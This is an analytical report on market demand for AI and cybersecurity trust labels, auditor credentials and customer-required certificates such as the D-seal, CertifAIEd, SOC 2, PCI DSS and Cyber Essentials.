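Price alone can't explain weak demand for trust labels, because Denmark has a much cheaper one, the D-seal. The Danish government presented a prototype in October 2019, and the scheme opened in 2021. The Danish Industry Foundation gave it 18 million kroner (Danish Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs, *New seal for IT-security and responsible data use is in its way*, 2019). Three business associations and the Danish Consumer Council founded it (Invest in Denmark, *Denmark is launching new labelling program for IT-security*).

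The D-seal covers a whole company. A company can assess itself for free and pays only if it asks for the outside review. Jensen (2021), the seal's director, listed fees from 2,800 kroner for a company with fewer than ten employees to 52,250 for one with 250 to 999 in *Danmarks nye mærkningsordning for it-sikkerhed og ansvarlig dataanvendelse*. Information Age's *Denmark launches seal of approval for tech* describes the fee for using the seal as annual. If so, the smallest companies would pay about 8,400 kroner over three years, roughly a twentieth of the Swiss label's lowest published price.

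Fees that low may not pay for much checking. The foundation's grant alone equaled the fees of more than 2,100 companies with 10 to 49 employees. A subsidy helps sustain a new label while companies and customers wait for each other, but the label will need that support at least until customers learn what it means.

The D-seal's meaning also varies by company. One of its eight criteria covers algorithms and AI, including human oversight and the quality of data and models. The number of requirements a company faces depends on its risk profile. A company in the lowest-risk group must list the ways it uses AI, but whether it must meet the AI criterion depends on the scope of its assessment. Two companies can therefore display the same seal even if the reviewer examined AI closely at only one of them.

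The number of companies holding the D-seal is much harder to find than the seal's price. The scheme was still attracting attention in 2026, when SecureFirst's *What is the D-mark?* recommended it as preparation for NIS2, the European Union's cybersecurity law, and as an advantage in public contracts. SecureFirst sells security training, so it benefits if companies pursue the seal. It also calls the seal Denmark's official certification scheme, whereas Jensen described the organisation behind it as private and independent, with support from the Danish Business Authority.

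The D-seal's emphasis seems to have shifted since its launch. Invest in Denmark presented it as part of the national AI strategy and as a way for consumers to choose companies that handle data responsibly. Dansk Industri is the largest of the business associations behind the seal, and its *Cyberpolitisk rapport 2025* (2025) lists the seal among cybersecurity solutions for small and medium-sized companies and proposes closer public-private cooperation on developing it. SecureFirst's summary of the requirements doesn't mention AI. The seal may have found a use as a beginner's certificate in IT security, which corporate customers already ask for.

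### Ethical products, national approval and licensed music

IEEE CertifAIEd comes closer to certifying the AI product itself. Its criteria cover transparency, accountability, privacy and algorithmic bias. The City of Vienna was an early holder of the certification. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) see the specification behind it as progress towards measuring an AI system's benefits, but consider it an open question whether companies have enough reason to adopt it.

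One difficulty for CertifAIEd is the number of alternatives. The Swiss foundation identified about 50 initiatives similar to its own. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a collection of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and notes that companies are unsure which ones to follow and whom to hire to check compliance. A customer has probably never seen any given mark before. If a supplier chooses CertifAIEd and the customer's questionnaire mentions only ISO/IEC 42001, the supplier has paid for the wrong certificate, even if the assessment was good.

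In 2019 Malta introduced a voluntary national AI certification programme under its Digital Innovation Authority, which it had set up the year before mainly for blockchain technology. Government backing addresses one of Atienza's objections to the Swiss label. But Malta has only about half a million people, so a technology company there will usually need customers abroad, and few of them will know the authority. Approval by a public body is most useful where that body can also require the certificate, or where customers know its reputation.

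Fairly Trained, a non-profit founded by the composer Ed Newton-Rex in January 2024, certifies that developers of generative AI models had permission to use the works they trained on. Newton-Rex had resigned from Stability AI over its view that training on copyrighted work without consent was legally acceptable. Nine companies held the certificate at the start, most of them makers of music software.

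This certificate meets Spence's condition for a useful signal unusually well, because qualifying costs far more for a developer that used unlicensed music. A developer that licensed all its music can apply without changing its product, but one that copied millions of songs from the internet would have to train a new model on licensed music. This difference holds only if the certifier can find out what was in the training data, and the certifier has to rely heavily on the developer for that information.

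Musicians benefit most from Fairly Trained's consent requirement, but they usually aren't the ones buying the software. An advertising agency that wants a cheap jingle gains nothing directly from the composer's consent. It may still pay for a certified model if it sympathises with musicians or fears a copyright lawsuit. Fear of a lawsuit is probably the more dependable motive, because it gives the agency a financial interest in how the developer treated musicians. That motive would weaken if courts decided that developers don't need permission to train on copyrighted music.

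### What people say and what they buy

Studies of AI labels have mostly asked people what they think of a labelled system. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others. Labels increased the survey participants' trust in AI and their stated willingness to use it, particularly when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that a label could ease concerns about personal data more readily than doubts about the system's performance.

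*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski et al., 2024) found less support for labels. Seals generally made no difference to participants' trust in an AI system, though they increased it among people who trusted the organisation that issued the seal. This is a problem for new certifiers, which have to earn people's trust before their seals can increase trust in an AI system.

Neither study measured purchases. A person who ticks "more willing to use" in a survey doesn't have to pay more, switch from a familiar app or even notice the label on a crowded screen. The shopping-seal experiments did measure purchases, but the seals mainly influenced new customers and shoppers at small retailers. Many people encounter AI in a product they already use. A company with a consumer app could run the same kind of experiment on an AI label and count how many new visitors sign up.

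In a 2025 Pew survey cited by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. This distrust doesn't establish demand for labels, because people can distrust a company and still use its product, especially if they distrust its competitors just as much.

### The argument for certifying outcomes

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that existing certificates fail partly because they measure the wrong thing. The Digital Trust Council, which published their paper in July 2026, favours independent certification, so one would expect a conclusion that more is needed. But the paper also explains in detail why responsible companies struggle to profit from their efforts.

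The paper distinguishes responsible AI, meaning the care a company takes, from trustworthy AI, meaning good results that outsiders can verify. Customers can't verify the results, so a careful company can't charge more than one that only claims to be careful. The researchers see this as an example of Akerlof's lemons problem. Publishing a system's weaknesses can also hurt the company, for the same legal reasons that a written audit can. Once a company has met the minimum requirements, it gains little by doing better.

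The researchers scored ten instruments, including laws, guidance and certificates, on qualities such as independence, measurement and coverage of a system's whole life. They rated only one as strong on market signalling, which is how well an instrument gives customers and other outsiders something they can act on.

| Market signalling | Instruments |
|---|---|
| Strong | Digital Trust Label |
| Partial | IEEE CertifAIEd; the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI; Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment |
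| None | ISO/IEC 42001; the US standards institute NIST's risk framework; OECD principles and guidance; UNESCO's recommendation and assessment tools; Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark; companies' own toolkits |

They also found that none of the ten requires evidence that an AI system actually benefits the people it serves.

These scores describe an instrument's design and are a poor guide to demand. ISO/IEC 42001 scored lowest for market signalling, yet several of the largest AI companies have bought it and offer it to their corporate customers. The Digital Trust Label scored highest but had five holders at the last published count. The researchers say the Swiss label has documented value in procurement, but their paper gives no figures for contracts won or customers gained.

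One proposed remedy is a certificate with several tiers. For the lowest tier, an independent body would verify evidence that many companies already have, such as safety tests, monitoring logs and incident records. Higher tiers would require increasingly strong evidence of good outcomes after release. The idea of grading evidence comes from medicine, where a randomised trial counts for more than an expert's opinion. The tiers are modelled on LEED, a rating system for green buildings with four levels. A building can earn a LEED certificate without a perfect score on every measure, and its owner has a reason to aim for the next level.

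The proposal's approach to measuring benefit is less developed. The researchers acknowledge that no set of measures is widely adopted, and they expect the thresholds to change as measurement improves. Evidence of outcomes also takes time to collect, so if a company needs a year of results to reach a higher tier, it may have replaced the model before it receives the certificate.

### Whether a better label would sell

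Tiers could help an employer choose among vendors that all hold the same pass-or-fail badge. But measuring outcomes makes a certificate more valuable to buyers only when they benefit from those outcomes. If a tiered certificate showed that only Ardent's software had led to better hires over the past year, an employer would have good reason to pay for that software. If it showed that Ardent rejects fewer qualified people with gaps in their employment, the benefit would go mainly to jobseekers, who aren't the customers.

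The researchers' best evidence of unmet demand is a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners. In it, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to be more financially successful. Only 27% felt their firm had expertise on the subject, and 14% (about eight people) rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The researchers conclude that investors would reward responsible companies if they could identify them.

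The same answers may also mean that investors will say in a survey that responsible AI makes companies more profitable, but don't consider it important enough to spend money on. If they were convinced, they could hire someone to assess it, as they already do for finances and patents, yet few have the expertise. People who agree to answer questions about responsible AI may also care about it more than other investors do. The survey did not test whether any of them would pay more for a share in a certified company.

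Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that buyers may care more about price, convenience, speed or brand, and write that a signal outside the places where decisions are made is "informationally interesting but commercially weak". They want purchasing rules, investors' checks, insurance prices and regulators to take account of certificates. This is sensible, but demand would then come from the institutions that require the label rather than from the label itself. Those institutions could create demand for a badly designed certificate just as easily, so a better design would mainly affect how much the public gained once companies had to apply.

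### How the older labels have lasted

A label's survival is weak evidence of demand, because an organisation with many other activities can keep a label going for years with few applicants. Denmark's D-seal and Switzerland's Digital Trust Label have both been on offer for more than four years, but neither relied on fees alone at the beginning. Business associations and a large grant supported the D-seal. A foundation and its partners developed the Digital Trust Label, and SGS later added it to a much larger auditing business. CertifAIEd belongs to an engineers' association that also has many other activities.

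The Danish and Swiss schemes also combine AI with security and data protection. Part of the Swiss audit overlaps with European data protection law and the security standard ISO/IEC 27001, and Jensen recommended the D-seal as a first step towards ISO/IEC 27001 certification. A company can therefore use much of the work elsewhere even if no customer recognises the label. This makes applying easier to justify, but it also makes it harder to tell whether holders wanted a label for trustworthy AI or help with security and privacy requirements they already had to meet.

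## Certifying the people and firms that audit AI

An AI product can change many times between audits, which was one of the problems with the Swiss label. Auditors' skills change more slowly, which is one reason to certify the people who check AI systems instead of the systems themselves. The British government has decided to start by certifying auditors.

### What a credential can show

Most uses of AI have no agreed standard that a product must meet, but a professional body can still test whether an auditor understands statistics, knows the relevant law and can recognise a conflict of interest. The cost of a credential is also spread over many audits. If an auditor carries out ten audits a year, an $800 exam for a credential that lasts two years adds $40 to the cost of each audit.

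But a credential shows what an auditor knew on the day of the exam, and the customer wants to know whether a particular audit is reliable. Suppose Ardent hires an auditor for three days and refuses to hand over any data on past applicants. Even a highly qualified auditor couldn't then find out whether the ranking software marks down older people. A credential also doesn't change who pays the auditor. In the Gujarat pollution experiment, auditors became more honest after the researchers changed who paid them and who checked their work.

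The risk of losing a credential can make auditors more honest. An accountant whose professional body expels them may never audit a company again, which gives them a good reason to report findings a client won't like. A voluntary credential gives AI auditors a weaker incentive because they can keep working if they lose it.

A credential's value also depends on who is hiring the auditor. A company that only wants a badge for its website has no reason to hire a better auditor than its customers demand, and may prefer a worse one. A police force testing software for its own use wants the auditor to find problems. Demand for qualified auditors should therefore be strongest where the organisation that hires the auditor also relies on the audit.

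### How Britain counts its assurance market

Britain's plans are based on the 2024 market study in which DSIT counted 524 suppliers of AI assurance. They employed about 12,600 people and produced £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value of what a business sells minus what it buys from other businesses). Most of the 524 do not specialise in assurance.

| Type of supplier | Firms |
|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 |
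| Diversified firms, which also sell other services | 182 |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 |
| Companies that assure the AI they use themselves | 33 |

The 84 specialists make up 16% of the firms and contribute £0.36 billion, just over a third of the total. Not all of them are auditors, because the study counts advice, training and testing software as assurance. Some of the diversified firms may do independent audits, so £0.36 billion isn't an upper limit on the third-party market. But the diversified firms and in-house users together employ only 4% of the workforce, or about 500 people across 215 firms. DSIT's later roadmap describes third-party firms as a relatively small part of the market.

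Even the term "third-party" has no settled meaning in AI auditing. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) reserve it for reviewers who have no contract with the company they examine. An auditor whom Ardent hires and pays would be second-party by that definition, but third-party by ISO's. Under the stricter definition, nearly all the independent auditing that companies now buy would not count as third-party.

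The forecasts are even rougher. The 2024 study estimated that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing as it had over the previous five years. Ten months later, DSIT raised the figure to £18.8 billion in its roadmap, provided that Britain overcomes the barriers to widespread AI adoption. The larger figure is therefore partly a forecast of how much AI British companies will use, and it doesn't show how many of them will want an outside auditor. The first forecast implies growth of about 18% a year and the second about 30%. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) gives 2030 as the date for nearly £20 billion, which would require growth of more than 60% a year.

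Frontier Economics, which estimated the market's size, names four barriers to its growth in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*. Three are familiar from the theory of certification: customers can't judge quality, some of the benefit goes to people who aren't paying, and companies wait for one another to act. The fourth is uncertainty about the AI market. Better auditors would help with the first barrier but would do little about the second, since Ardent's jobseekers would still not be the ones buying the audit.

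### Why the roadmap starts with people

DSIT's September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance lists four barriers, but all of them concern the supply of assurance.

- Quality: customers can't tell which services are good. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum review in which 38% of AI governance tools mentioned, recommended or used faulty metrics.
- Skills: assurance firms struggle to find people who combine knowledge of machine learning, law and governance.
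- Access to information: companies are reluctant to show auditors their data and models, and may not know what an auditor needs.
- Innovation: testing methods have to keep up with AI, and investors have little incentive to fund them. DSIT set up an £11 million fund for new ones.

DSIT considered three models for improving quality. The government could support certificates or a register for individual professionals. It could encourage certification of particular processes, such as a firm's method of testing for bias. Or it could rely on UKAS to accredit whole firms. DSIT left certificates for AI products out of the exercise.

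Customers would learn most about the work itself from process certification, which covers how an auditor tests a system. DSIT rejected it for now because many of the standards are new and little used, and certifying a method might suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. Assurance firms also combine methods differently for each client, and a certificate could discourage them from switching to a better method when one appears. Experience in cybersecurity was also discouraging, because approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost.

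The same shortage of standards also hindered accreditation. UKAS can accredit a certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 because that standard exists, but most of the services assurance firms sell have no comparable standard.

DSIT judged that certifying individual professionals had the greatest potential in the near term. It suggested auditing as the first specialism because it is more mature than the rest of the field, but thought an official regulator for the profession would be premature. Nobody had agreed on what AI auditors should know, which a certification exam would have to test.

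Groves and colleagues' interviews with 15 practitioners and experts show how hard that agreement may be to reach. The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance requires technical, legal and risk-management knowledge but disagreed about how to apply it. Some used "audit" loosely to describe their services to clients, while others, with experience in fields such as finance, wanted to reserve the word for its precise regulatory meaning. They also doubted that one person could master all three subjects and preferred teams of specialists. If they are right, certifying individuals is poorly suited to work done by teams. Groves and colleagues suggest separate certification tracks for different specialisms, which would make each certificate more accurate but give customers more titles to learn.

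Accountants may not think AI needs a new profession. ICAEW, the institute for chartered accountants in England and Wales, points out in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) that auditors can already apply ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work beyond a company's accounts. ICAEW also has its own code of ethics, though it accepts that people can debate whether the existing standard is enough. But a large accounting firm has little need for a new title if it can already offer clients a familiar kind of report, signed by a member of a recognised profession.

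### The consortium's first months

DSIT handed the next stage to a consortium, which started in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads it. The other founding members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that co-published *Going pro?*. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the consortium is to produce the following in its first year:

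- a framework of the skills that AI assurance requires;
- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering those who follow it;
- a description of the information auditors need from their clients;
- recommendations on data standards and on compatibility with other countries' rules;
- recommendations on how the profession should grow.

The information requirements could affect the quality of audits more than the code. With a well-drafted list, an auditor could tell Ardent that a bias audit requires records of past applicants, and if the auditor hadn't seen them, Ardent's customers could ask why. The list would be voluntary too, although DSIT has promised to explore ways to put such guidelines into practice.

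The work was still at an early stage in late September. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a speech in which Emma Logan of BCS said the consortium was helping to build foundations for an "emerging profession". The first year runs until about June 2027, and a professional certificate would come only after that. The consortium hasn't yet decided whether to certify people, register them or do both.

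Logan compared AI assurance with medicine and law, but those professions can stop a member from working, which the consortium won't be able to do under its voluntary code.

### What holds back customers in defence and security

Defence ministries, intelligence agencies and police forces are promising customers for qualified auditors, because they intend to use the systems themselves and their mistakes can kill people. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers, held between August and October 2025. The researchers are from the Alan Turing Institute and Imperial College London, which supported the study.

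Intelligence agencies mostly check their own AI, because they adopted it before there were outside firms to hire. The armed forces have fewer AI specialists, and several interviewees said outside help was critical. Police forces have already bought outside help for live facial recognition. They turned to the National Physical Laboratory for tests of accuracy and bias, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company.

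The lack of certification deters some of these customers. Without it, officials can't easily judge which assurance providers are good or which service they need, so they often adapt their own procedures instead. Karner and colleagues recommend certifying providers and support DSIT's plan for a professional scheme. They also report a concern that the accrediting bodies may not know enough about defence to judge providers.

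But most of the obstacles they found would remain even if every auditor in Britain were certified. Much of the money for autonomous systems in British defence won't arrive until 2027, and procurement is slow. Secrecy restricts assurance work to firms and people with security clearance. Some organisations have no realistic place to test a system. Others treat their own staff as free, or don't want outsiders to do the work. One interviewee said colleagues saw assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem", and some officials assume that any system they buy has already been checked.

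Fifteen interviews can't establish how common each attitude is, and few other industries deal with so much secrecy. Still, these customers have strong reasons to want thorough audits, and a shortage of trustworthy auditors only partly explains why they don't buy more. Interviewees said that a Ministry of Defence policy on dependable AI did help, by giving officials and suppliers a common starting point. The policy required them to do something about assurance but left much of the detail open.

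### The credentials already on sale

People can already get a qualification without waiting for the consortium. The best-known options come from two US-based professional associations and from training providers that teach ISO standards.

The IAPP, originally an association for privacy professionals, introduced its Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate in 2024. Candidates sit a multiple-choice exam on how AI works, the laws that apply to it and how to manage its risks. At launch the exam cost $799 for non-members. Because the certificate is a governance qualification, it suits the person who writes Ardent's AI policy at least as well as the person who audits it.

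ISACA, an association for information-systems auditors, followed in 2025 with a credential called Advanced in AI Audit. It is open only to people who already hold a recognised qualification, such as ISACA's own certificate for information-systems auditors or an accountancy title. This requirement makes the credential a better indicator of auditing skill, though the earlier qualification already provided much of that information.

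Lead auditor courses for ISO/IEC 42001 usually last about five days and end with an exam. They teach people to audit a management system, not to test an AI product. Some providers, such as PECB in Canada, also consider experience. PECB gives people who pass the exam without experience the title of provisional auditor. The full title requires several years of work and hundreds of hours of auditing. A customer who sees only "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on someone's profile may not know which title that person holds.

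The number of people who hold these credentials wouldn't measure how much employers want them, because many candidates pay for an exam in the hope of getting a job. Pay is also a poor measure. If holders of ISACA's certificate earn more than other auditors, one reason will be that they were already qualified auditors before they took the exam. Job advertisements are more useful if one separates those that require a credential from those that only list it as desirable, since an employer can list a desirable credential at no cost.

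Research for DSIT's roadmap found that assurance providers rely on training their own auditors because the relevant courses are expensive and lack practical use. DSIT also found that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates in AI assurance. It said the IAPP's certificate and others may teach some of the right skills, but it saw no clear and accessible route into AI auditing.

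Interest is greater among the people who would hold a credential and among the general public. Logan reported that four in five BCS members want recognised training or certification in ethics. The Engineering Council described a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 British adults in which 82% said that IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be registered, and 75% said they would trust a professional more for being on a public register. As in the surveys about AI labels, respondents weren't asked to pay, so employers may still choose a cheaper auditor who isn't registered.

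Regulation could give the exams more substance as well as more candidates. In *ISACA CEO says AI compliance will be like 'SOX on steroids'* (Shepherd, 2026), ISACA's chief executive, Erik Prusch, compares AI compliance with the work that followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 American law that made listed companies document and test their financial controls. He recalls that companies needed several years to learn what the law required, even though they had a regulation to follow. AI auditors have no settled framework, so the rules tested in this year's exam may change by next year. ISACA benefits when companies expect a lot of compliance work, but Prusch's comparison is fair on this point.

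### The Pentagon's list of exams

Information security had similar credentials, and people had similar doubts about their value, when the US Defense Department made such credentials a condition of employment. A 2005 manual, known as 8570, covered all soldiers, civilian employees and contractors who protected the department's information systems. It sorted their jobs into categories and levels and listed the commercial certificates acceptable for each. A technician might need Security+, an exam from the industry association CompTIA, while a senior manager might need the more advanced CISSP. The list also included ISACA's certificate for information-systems auditors.

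Employees had six months after starting a job to qualify, but contractors had to hold the certificate before they began. The department's contract terms barred uncertified contractor staff from its systems for this kind of work. Contractors therefore paid an exam fee of a few hundred dollars to be eligible for the job at all, rather than to earn a slightly higher salary. The exam was worth taking even if hiring managers didn't believe it made anyone better at security.

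The rule created steady demand because people kept changing jobs and certificates kept expiring. It also ended the waiting problem at once, because candidates knew which exams the department would accept, training companies knew which courses to offer, and other employers could expect plenty of applicants with the same few certificates. The department listed a certificate only if its issuer was accredited under the international standard for certifying people. DSIT found no AI assurance certificate in Britain that would have met the equivalent condition.

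High demand doesn't prove that the department's networks became safer. A technician can pass Security+ and still leave a server unprotected, just as a certified AI auditor can miss a bias. Under a replacement manual issued in 2023, people can meet the basic requirement through a degree or approved training instead of a commercial exam, but they must also show on the job that they can do the work. This second requirement addresses the main weakness of an exam, but it depends on a supervisor who sees the person's work. The client of an outside AI auditor seldom knows enough to judge the auditor's work.

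Britain could write a similar list for public contracts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose something close to this for firms, in which the government's AI Security Institute would help set requirements for assurance in areas such as critical infrastructure and UKAS would certify the firms that meet them. Public bodies would then have a list of approved suppliers, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect the certificate to help those firms win private contracts too. A rule for individual auditors would be simpler to introduce once the consortium has agreed on what they should know, but it would not cover a firm's working methods and conflicts of interest.

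### Optional and compulsory credentials

Economists who study occupations distinguish certification, which lets anyone do the work but reserves a title for those who qualify, from licensing, which reserves the work itself. All the AI audit credentials described here are certifications in this sense. The Pentagon's rule falls in between, because a person without Security+ couldn't protect a military network but could still do the same job for a bank.

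In a 2013 study based on a survey of American workers, Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found that licensed workers earned about 18% more than comparable unlicensed ones, while government certification had a much smaller effect. Part of the 18% may reflect better work, and part may reflect higher prices, because a licence keeps competitors out. The study can't fully separate the two. The higher pay is a reason to sit the exam either way, so a compulsory credential can attract plenty of candidates without improving anyone's work.

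If the law allowed only registered auditors to examine AI systems, customers such as Ardent would have fewer auditors to choose from and would pay more for an audit. Assurance firms already say they can't find enough skilled people, so a strict rule introduced now could leave some systems with no outside check. It might also exclude the statisticians and social scientists whom Groves and colleagues' interviewees wanted on their teams, unless the rule applied only to the person who signs the report. An optional credential avoids these problems but leaves Ardent free to hire a cheaper, unregistered auditor.

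BCS policy recommendations call for the government to require a much larger group, AI practitioners, to register professionally, ideally with chartered status. BCS awards one such status, Chartered IT Professional, which now recognises expertise in AI. BCS may well be right that standards are needed, but it would gain members from compulsory registration even if the quality of AI systems stayed the same.

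To find out whether a credential should be compulsory, a government could borrow a method from Gujarat and have a second team repeat a random sample of AI audits, some originally done by registered auditors and some by unregistered ones. It could then compare how many serious problems each group had missed. This would be practical for a defined task such as testing recruitment software for age bias. If registered auditors missed just as many problems, requiring registration would make audits more expensive without making them better.

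## Certificates that customers and governments require

A customer can make a certificate compulsory in practice by refusing to buy from suppliers that don't have one, even if the law doesn't require it. The security certificates that are most widespread in business spread mainly because customers insisted on them. These certificates are the best available guide to what would happen to an AI certificate if large buyers began to demand it.

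### How one customer can end the waiting

In the earlier example, an audit cost 60,000. When 30% of customers checked for certificates, the first safe vendor to apply could expect only 43,200 in return, so each vendor waited for the others. Now suppose a supermarket chain announces that from January it will buy recruitment software only from certified vendors. Ardent earns a profit of 100,000 a year from the chain and has a 90% chance of passing the audit. By applying, it can expect to keep 90,000 of that profit, which is more than the audit costs, even if no other customer has heard of the certificate.

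The chain's other suppliers make the same calculation. Each new certificate makes it costlier to go without one, even for vendors that have never dealt with the chain. Once 32 of the 60 safe vendors have applied, the premium for a certified product rises from 16 to about 22.5. The other 28 can then expect to earn more than 60,000 from applying, so they apply too, and the gatekeeper has to persuade only about half of the safe vendors.

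The requirement can also extend to suppliers. Ardent rents computers from one company and buys a language model from another. If the standard requires Ardent to check its suppliers, the easiest way to do so is to ask them for the same certificate.

However, a very large customer can lead unsafe vendors to apply. An unsafe vendor with a 30% chance of passing won't spend 60,000 seeking a certificate to protect a contract worth 100,000, but it will if the contract is worth more than 200,000. Auditors then need to be stricter, as they do when more customers check, but a customer or government that only asks whether a supplier has a certificate gives them no reason to be.

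### SOC 2 and the supplier questionnaire

SOC 2 became a normal condition of selling software to large American companies, although no general law requires it. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on how well a company protects the data it handles for others. Customers were already asking for evidence of security when the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants introduced SOC 2 in 2011. Software companies had often shown them a SAS 70 report, which accountants had designed for outsourced work that affected a client's financial statements.

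A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year. A Type 2 report also lists the auditor's tests and any failures, so a customer learns far more from it than from a one-page ISO certificate. But companies usually share the report only under a confidentiality agreement, and there is no public register for counting how many companies have one.

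Banks were among the customers that insisted on SOC reports, partly because their regulators expected them to check the companies they depended on. In 2013, guidance from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency mentioned SOC reports as something a bank could review. Regulators therefore helped create a requirement that looks purely private. Once a software company had a report for one bank, it could show it to the next customer at no extra cost, and other purchasing departments began asking about SOC reports in their questionnaires.

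SOC 2 also gives companies a reason to ask their own suppliers for a report. Its criteria require a company to assess and manage the risks its suppliers create, and the auditor looks for evidence of this. A payroll company therefore asks its cloud provider for a SOC 2 report, and the cloud provider may ask the owner of its data centre.

### Card payments and fines

The card networks had even more power over shops than banks had over software companies, because a shop that can't accept cards loses much of its business. Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB aligned their security rules in a common standard, PCI DSS, in December 2004. It has twelve main requirements, such as protecting stored card numbers and limiting which employees can see them.

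Visa has a contract with the bank that handles a corner shop's card payments, but not with the shop itself. The bank has its own contract with the shop. If the shop breaks the rules, Visa can fine the bank, which can recover the money from the shop. The shop must also manage the compliance of any company that handles card data on its behalf. A merchant with more than six million Visa transactions a year needs a full annual assessment, while most small shops complete a self-assessment questionnaire.

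Merchants were slow to comply with the standard after its publication. In December 2006 Visa announced that it would fine banks between $5,000 and $25,000 a month for each large merchant that failed to prove compliance by a deadline in late 2007. It also offered banks $20 million in rewards. By the end of 2007, according to Visa, more than three quarters of its largest American merchants had proved compliance, up from a small minority early in 2006. The fines and rewards are the most likely reason for the increase, since the standard and the danger from hackers had both existed before it.

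Many merchants that pass the annual assessment don't stay compliant. Verizon, whose staff assess companies against PCI DSS, reported that 55% of the organisations it examined in 2016 were still fully compliant at a check between annual assessments, but only 28% were in 2019. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and by the end of the year thieves had stolen the details of 40 million of its customers' cards.

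Verizon also reported in 2015 that none of the companies whose breaches it had investigated over ten years had been fully compliant when the breach occurred. This may mean that the standard works when companies follow it, or only that PCI DSS has so many detailed requirements, numbering in the hundreds, that investigators will nearly always find a missed one after a theft.

### Twelve years of Cyber Essentials

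The British government launched the Cyber Essentials certificate in 2014 and began requiring it that October for central government contracts that involve personal data or certain IT products and services. It covers five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, limits on who has access, and defences against malware. A company answers a questionnaire and a certifier checks the answers. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, the certifier also tests the company's systems.

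The requirement also applies to foreign suppliers. The American software company Salesforce lets customers download its British certificate, and its *UK Cyber Essentials Certificate* mentions the government contracts for which the scheme is mandatory.

Certifiers issued 46,245 Cyber Essentials certificates in the year to June 2026, almost 20% more than in the previous year, according to CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), which draws on government data. The government's total of 61,430 includes companies with Cyber Essentials Plus twice, because they all hold the standard certificate too. The 46,245 certificates equal 3.3% of British businesses with employees, or about 0.8% of all 5.5 million businesses. The actual share of businesses with a certificate is slightly lower, because one company can hold several.

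| Employees | Certificates, year to June 2026 | Share of such businesses | Share a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 or more | 4,302 | 51.6% | 45.6% |
| 50–249 | 9,151 | 23.8% | 20.2% |
| 10–49 | 16,237 | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| 1–9 | 16,555 | 1.4% | 1.2% |

The fee probably isn't what stops the smallest firms from getting certified, since they pay only about £320 plus tax, though some would have to spend more on their computers before they could pass. Buyers that require a certificate can influence only the firms in their supply chains. A hairdresser with four employees, for example, doesn't sell to the government, and its customers don't ask how it updates its software.

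The reasons companies give when they apply show roughly how much of the demand comes from outside requirements. In the year to June 2026, 11% of certificates were for companies that needed one for a government contract, and 12% were for a commercial contract. Including those required by regulators, insurers and grant providers, the total was 29%. The most common reason, at 40%, was to give customers confidence. CyberSmart points out that some of these companies may have felt the same pressure as those whose contracts required a certificate.

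The same data gives limited support to the idea that a government requirement spreads through private business. In the year to June 2024, more companies cited government contracts than commercial ones, and the reverse is now true. But commercial contracts accounted for about one certificate in eight in both years, so written requirements from private customers have grown only as fast as the scheme as a whole.

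Companies that join tend to stay. The number of renewals in each quarter has been 85% to 90% of the number of certificates issued a year earlier. Companies would probably drop the mark faster if they bought it only for a press release.

The government is now trying to extend the requirement further down supply chains. In a message in Defence Digital's *One year of Defence Cyber Certification* (2026), Eleanor Fairford of the Ministry of Defence asked all the ministry's industry partners to reach the lowest level of its certificate by 31 December 2026. That level includes Cyber Essentials. She also told suppliers to set suitable deadlines for their subcontractors.

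A voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge aims to do the same in the wider economy. In May, DSIT (2026) said signatories would commit to requiring Cyber Essentials standards across their supply chains. By September, CyberSmart, a founding signatory, was describing a commitment to require the certificate where the risk warrants it. If that is the final wording, each company can decide how many of its suppliers need one.

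### Singapore's router rule

Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, launched in 2020, rates internet-connected devices on four levels. The label is voluntary for most household devices, including cameras and smart lights, but home routers sold there have needed at least Level 1 since 2021.

*Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers (Factsheet)* (2026), from Singapore's ministry for digital development (MDDI), reports that 870 products had earned the label by mid-February 2026. It doesn't count routers separately. The public register, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*, gives a rough indication of their share, since its ten newest entries at about the same time were all Wi-Fi routers. The register listed only 516 products, perhaps because labels expire after three years.

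Ten entries are a small sample, and nine of them came from one manufacturer, ASUS, on a single day. They still suggest that routers, the compulsory category, supply a large part of the scheme's business, even though a household may own one router and a dozen other connected devices. Every router legally on sale meets the minimum. The share of cameras or light bulbs that meet it can't be calculated without knowing how many models are on the market.

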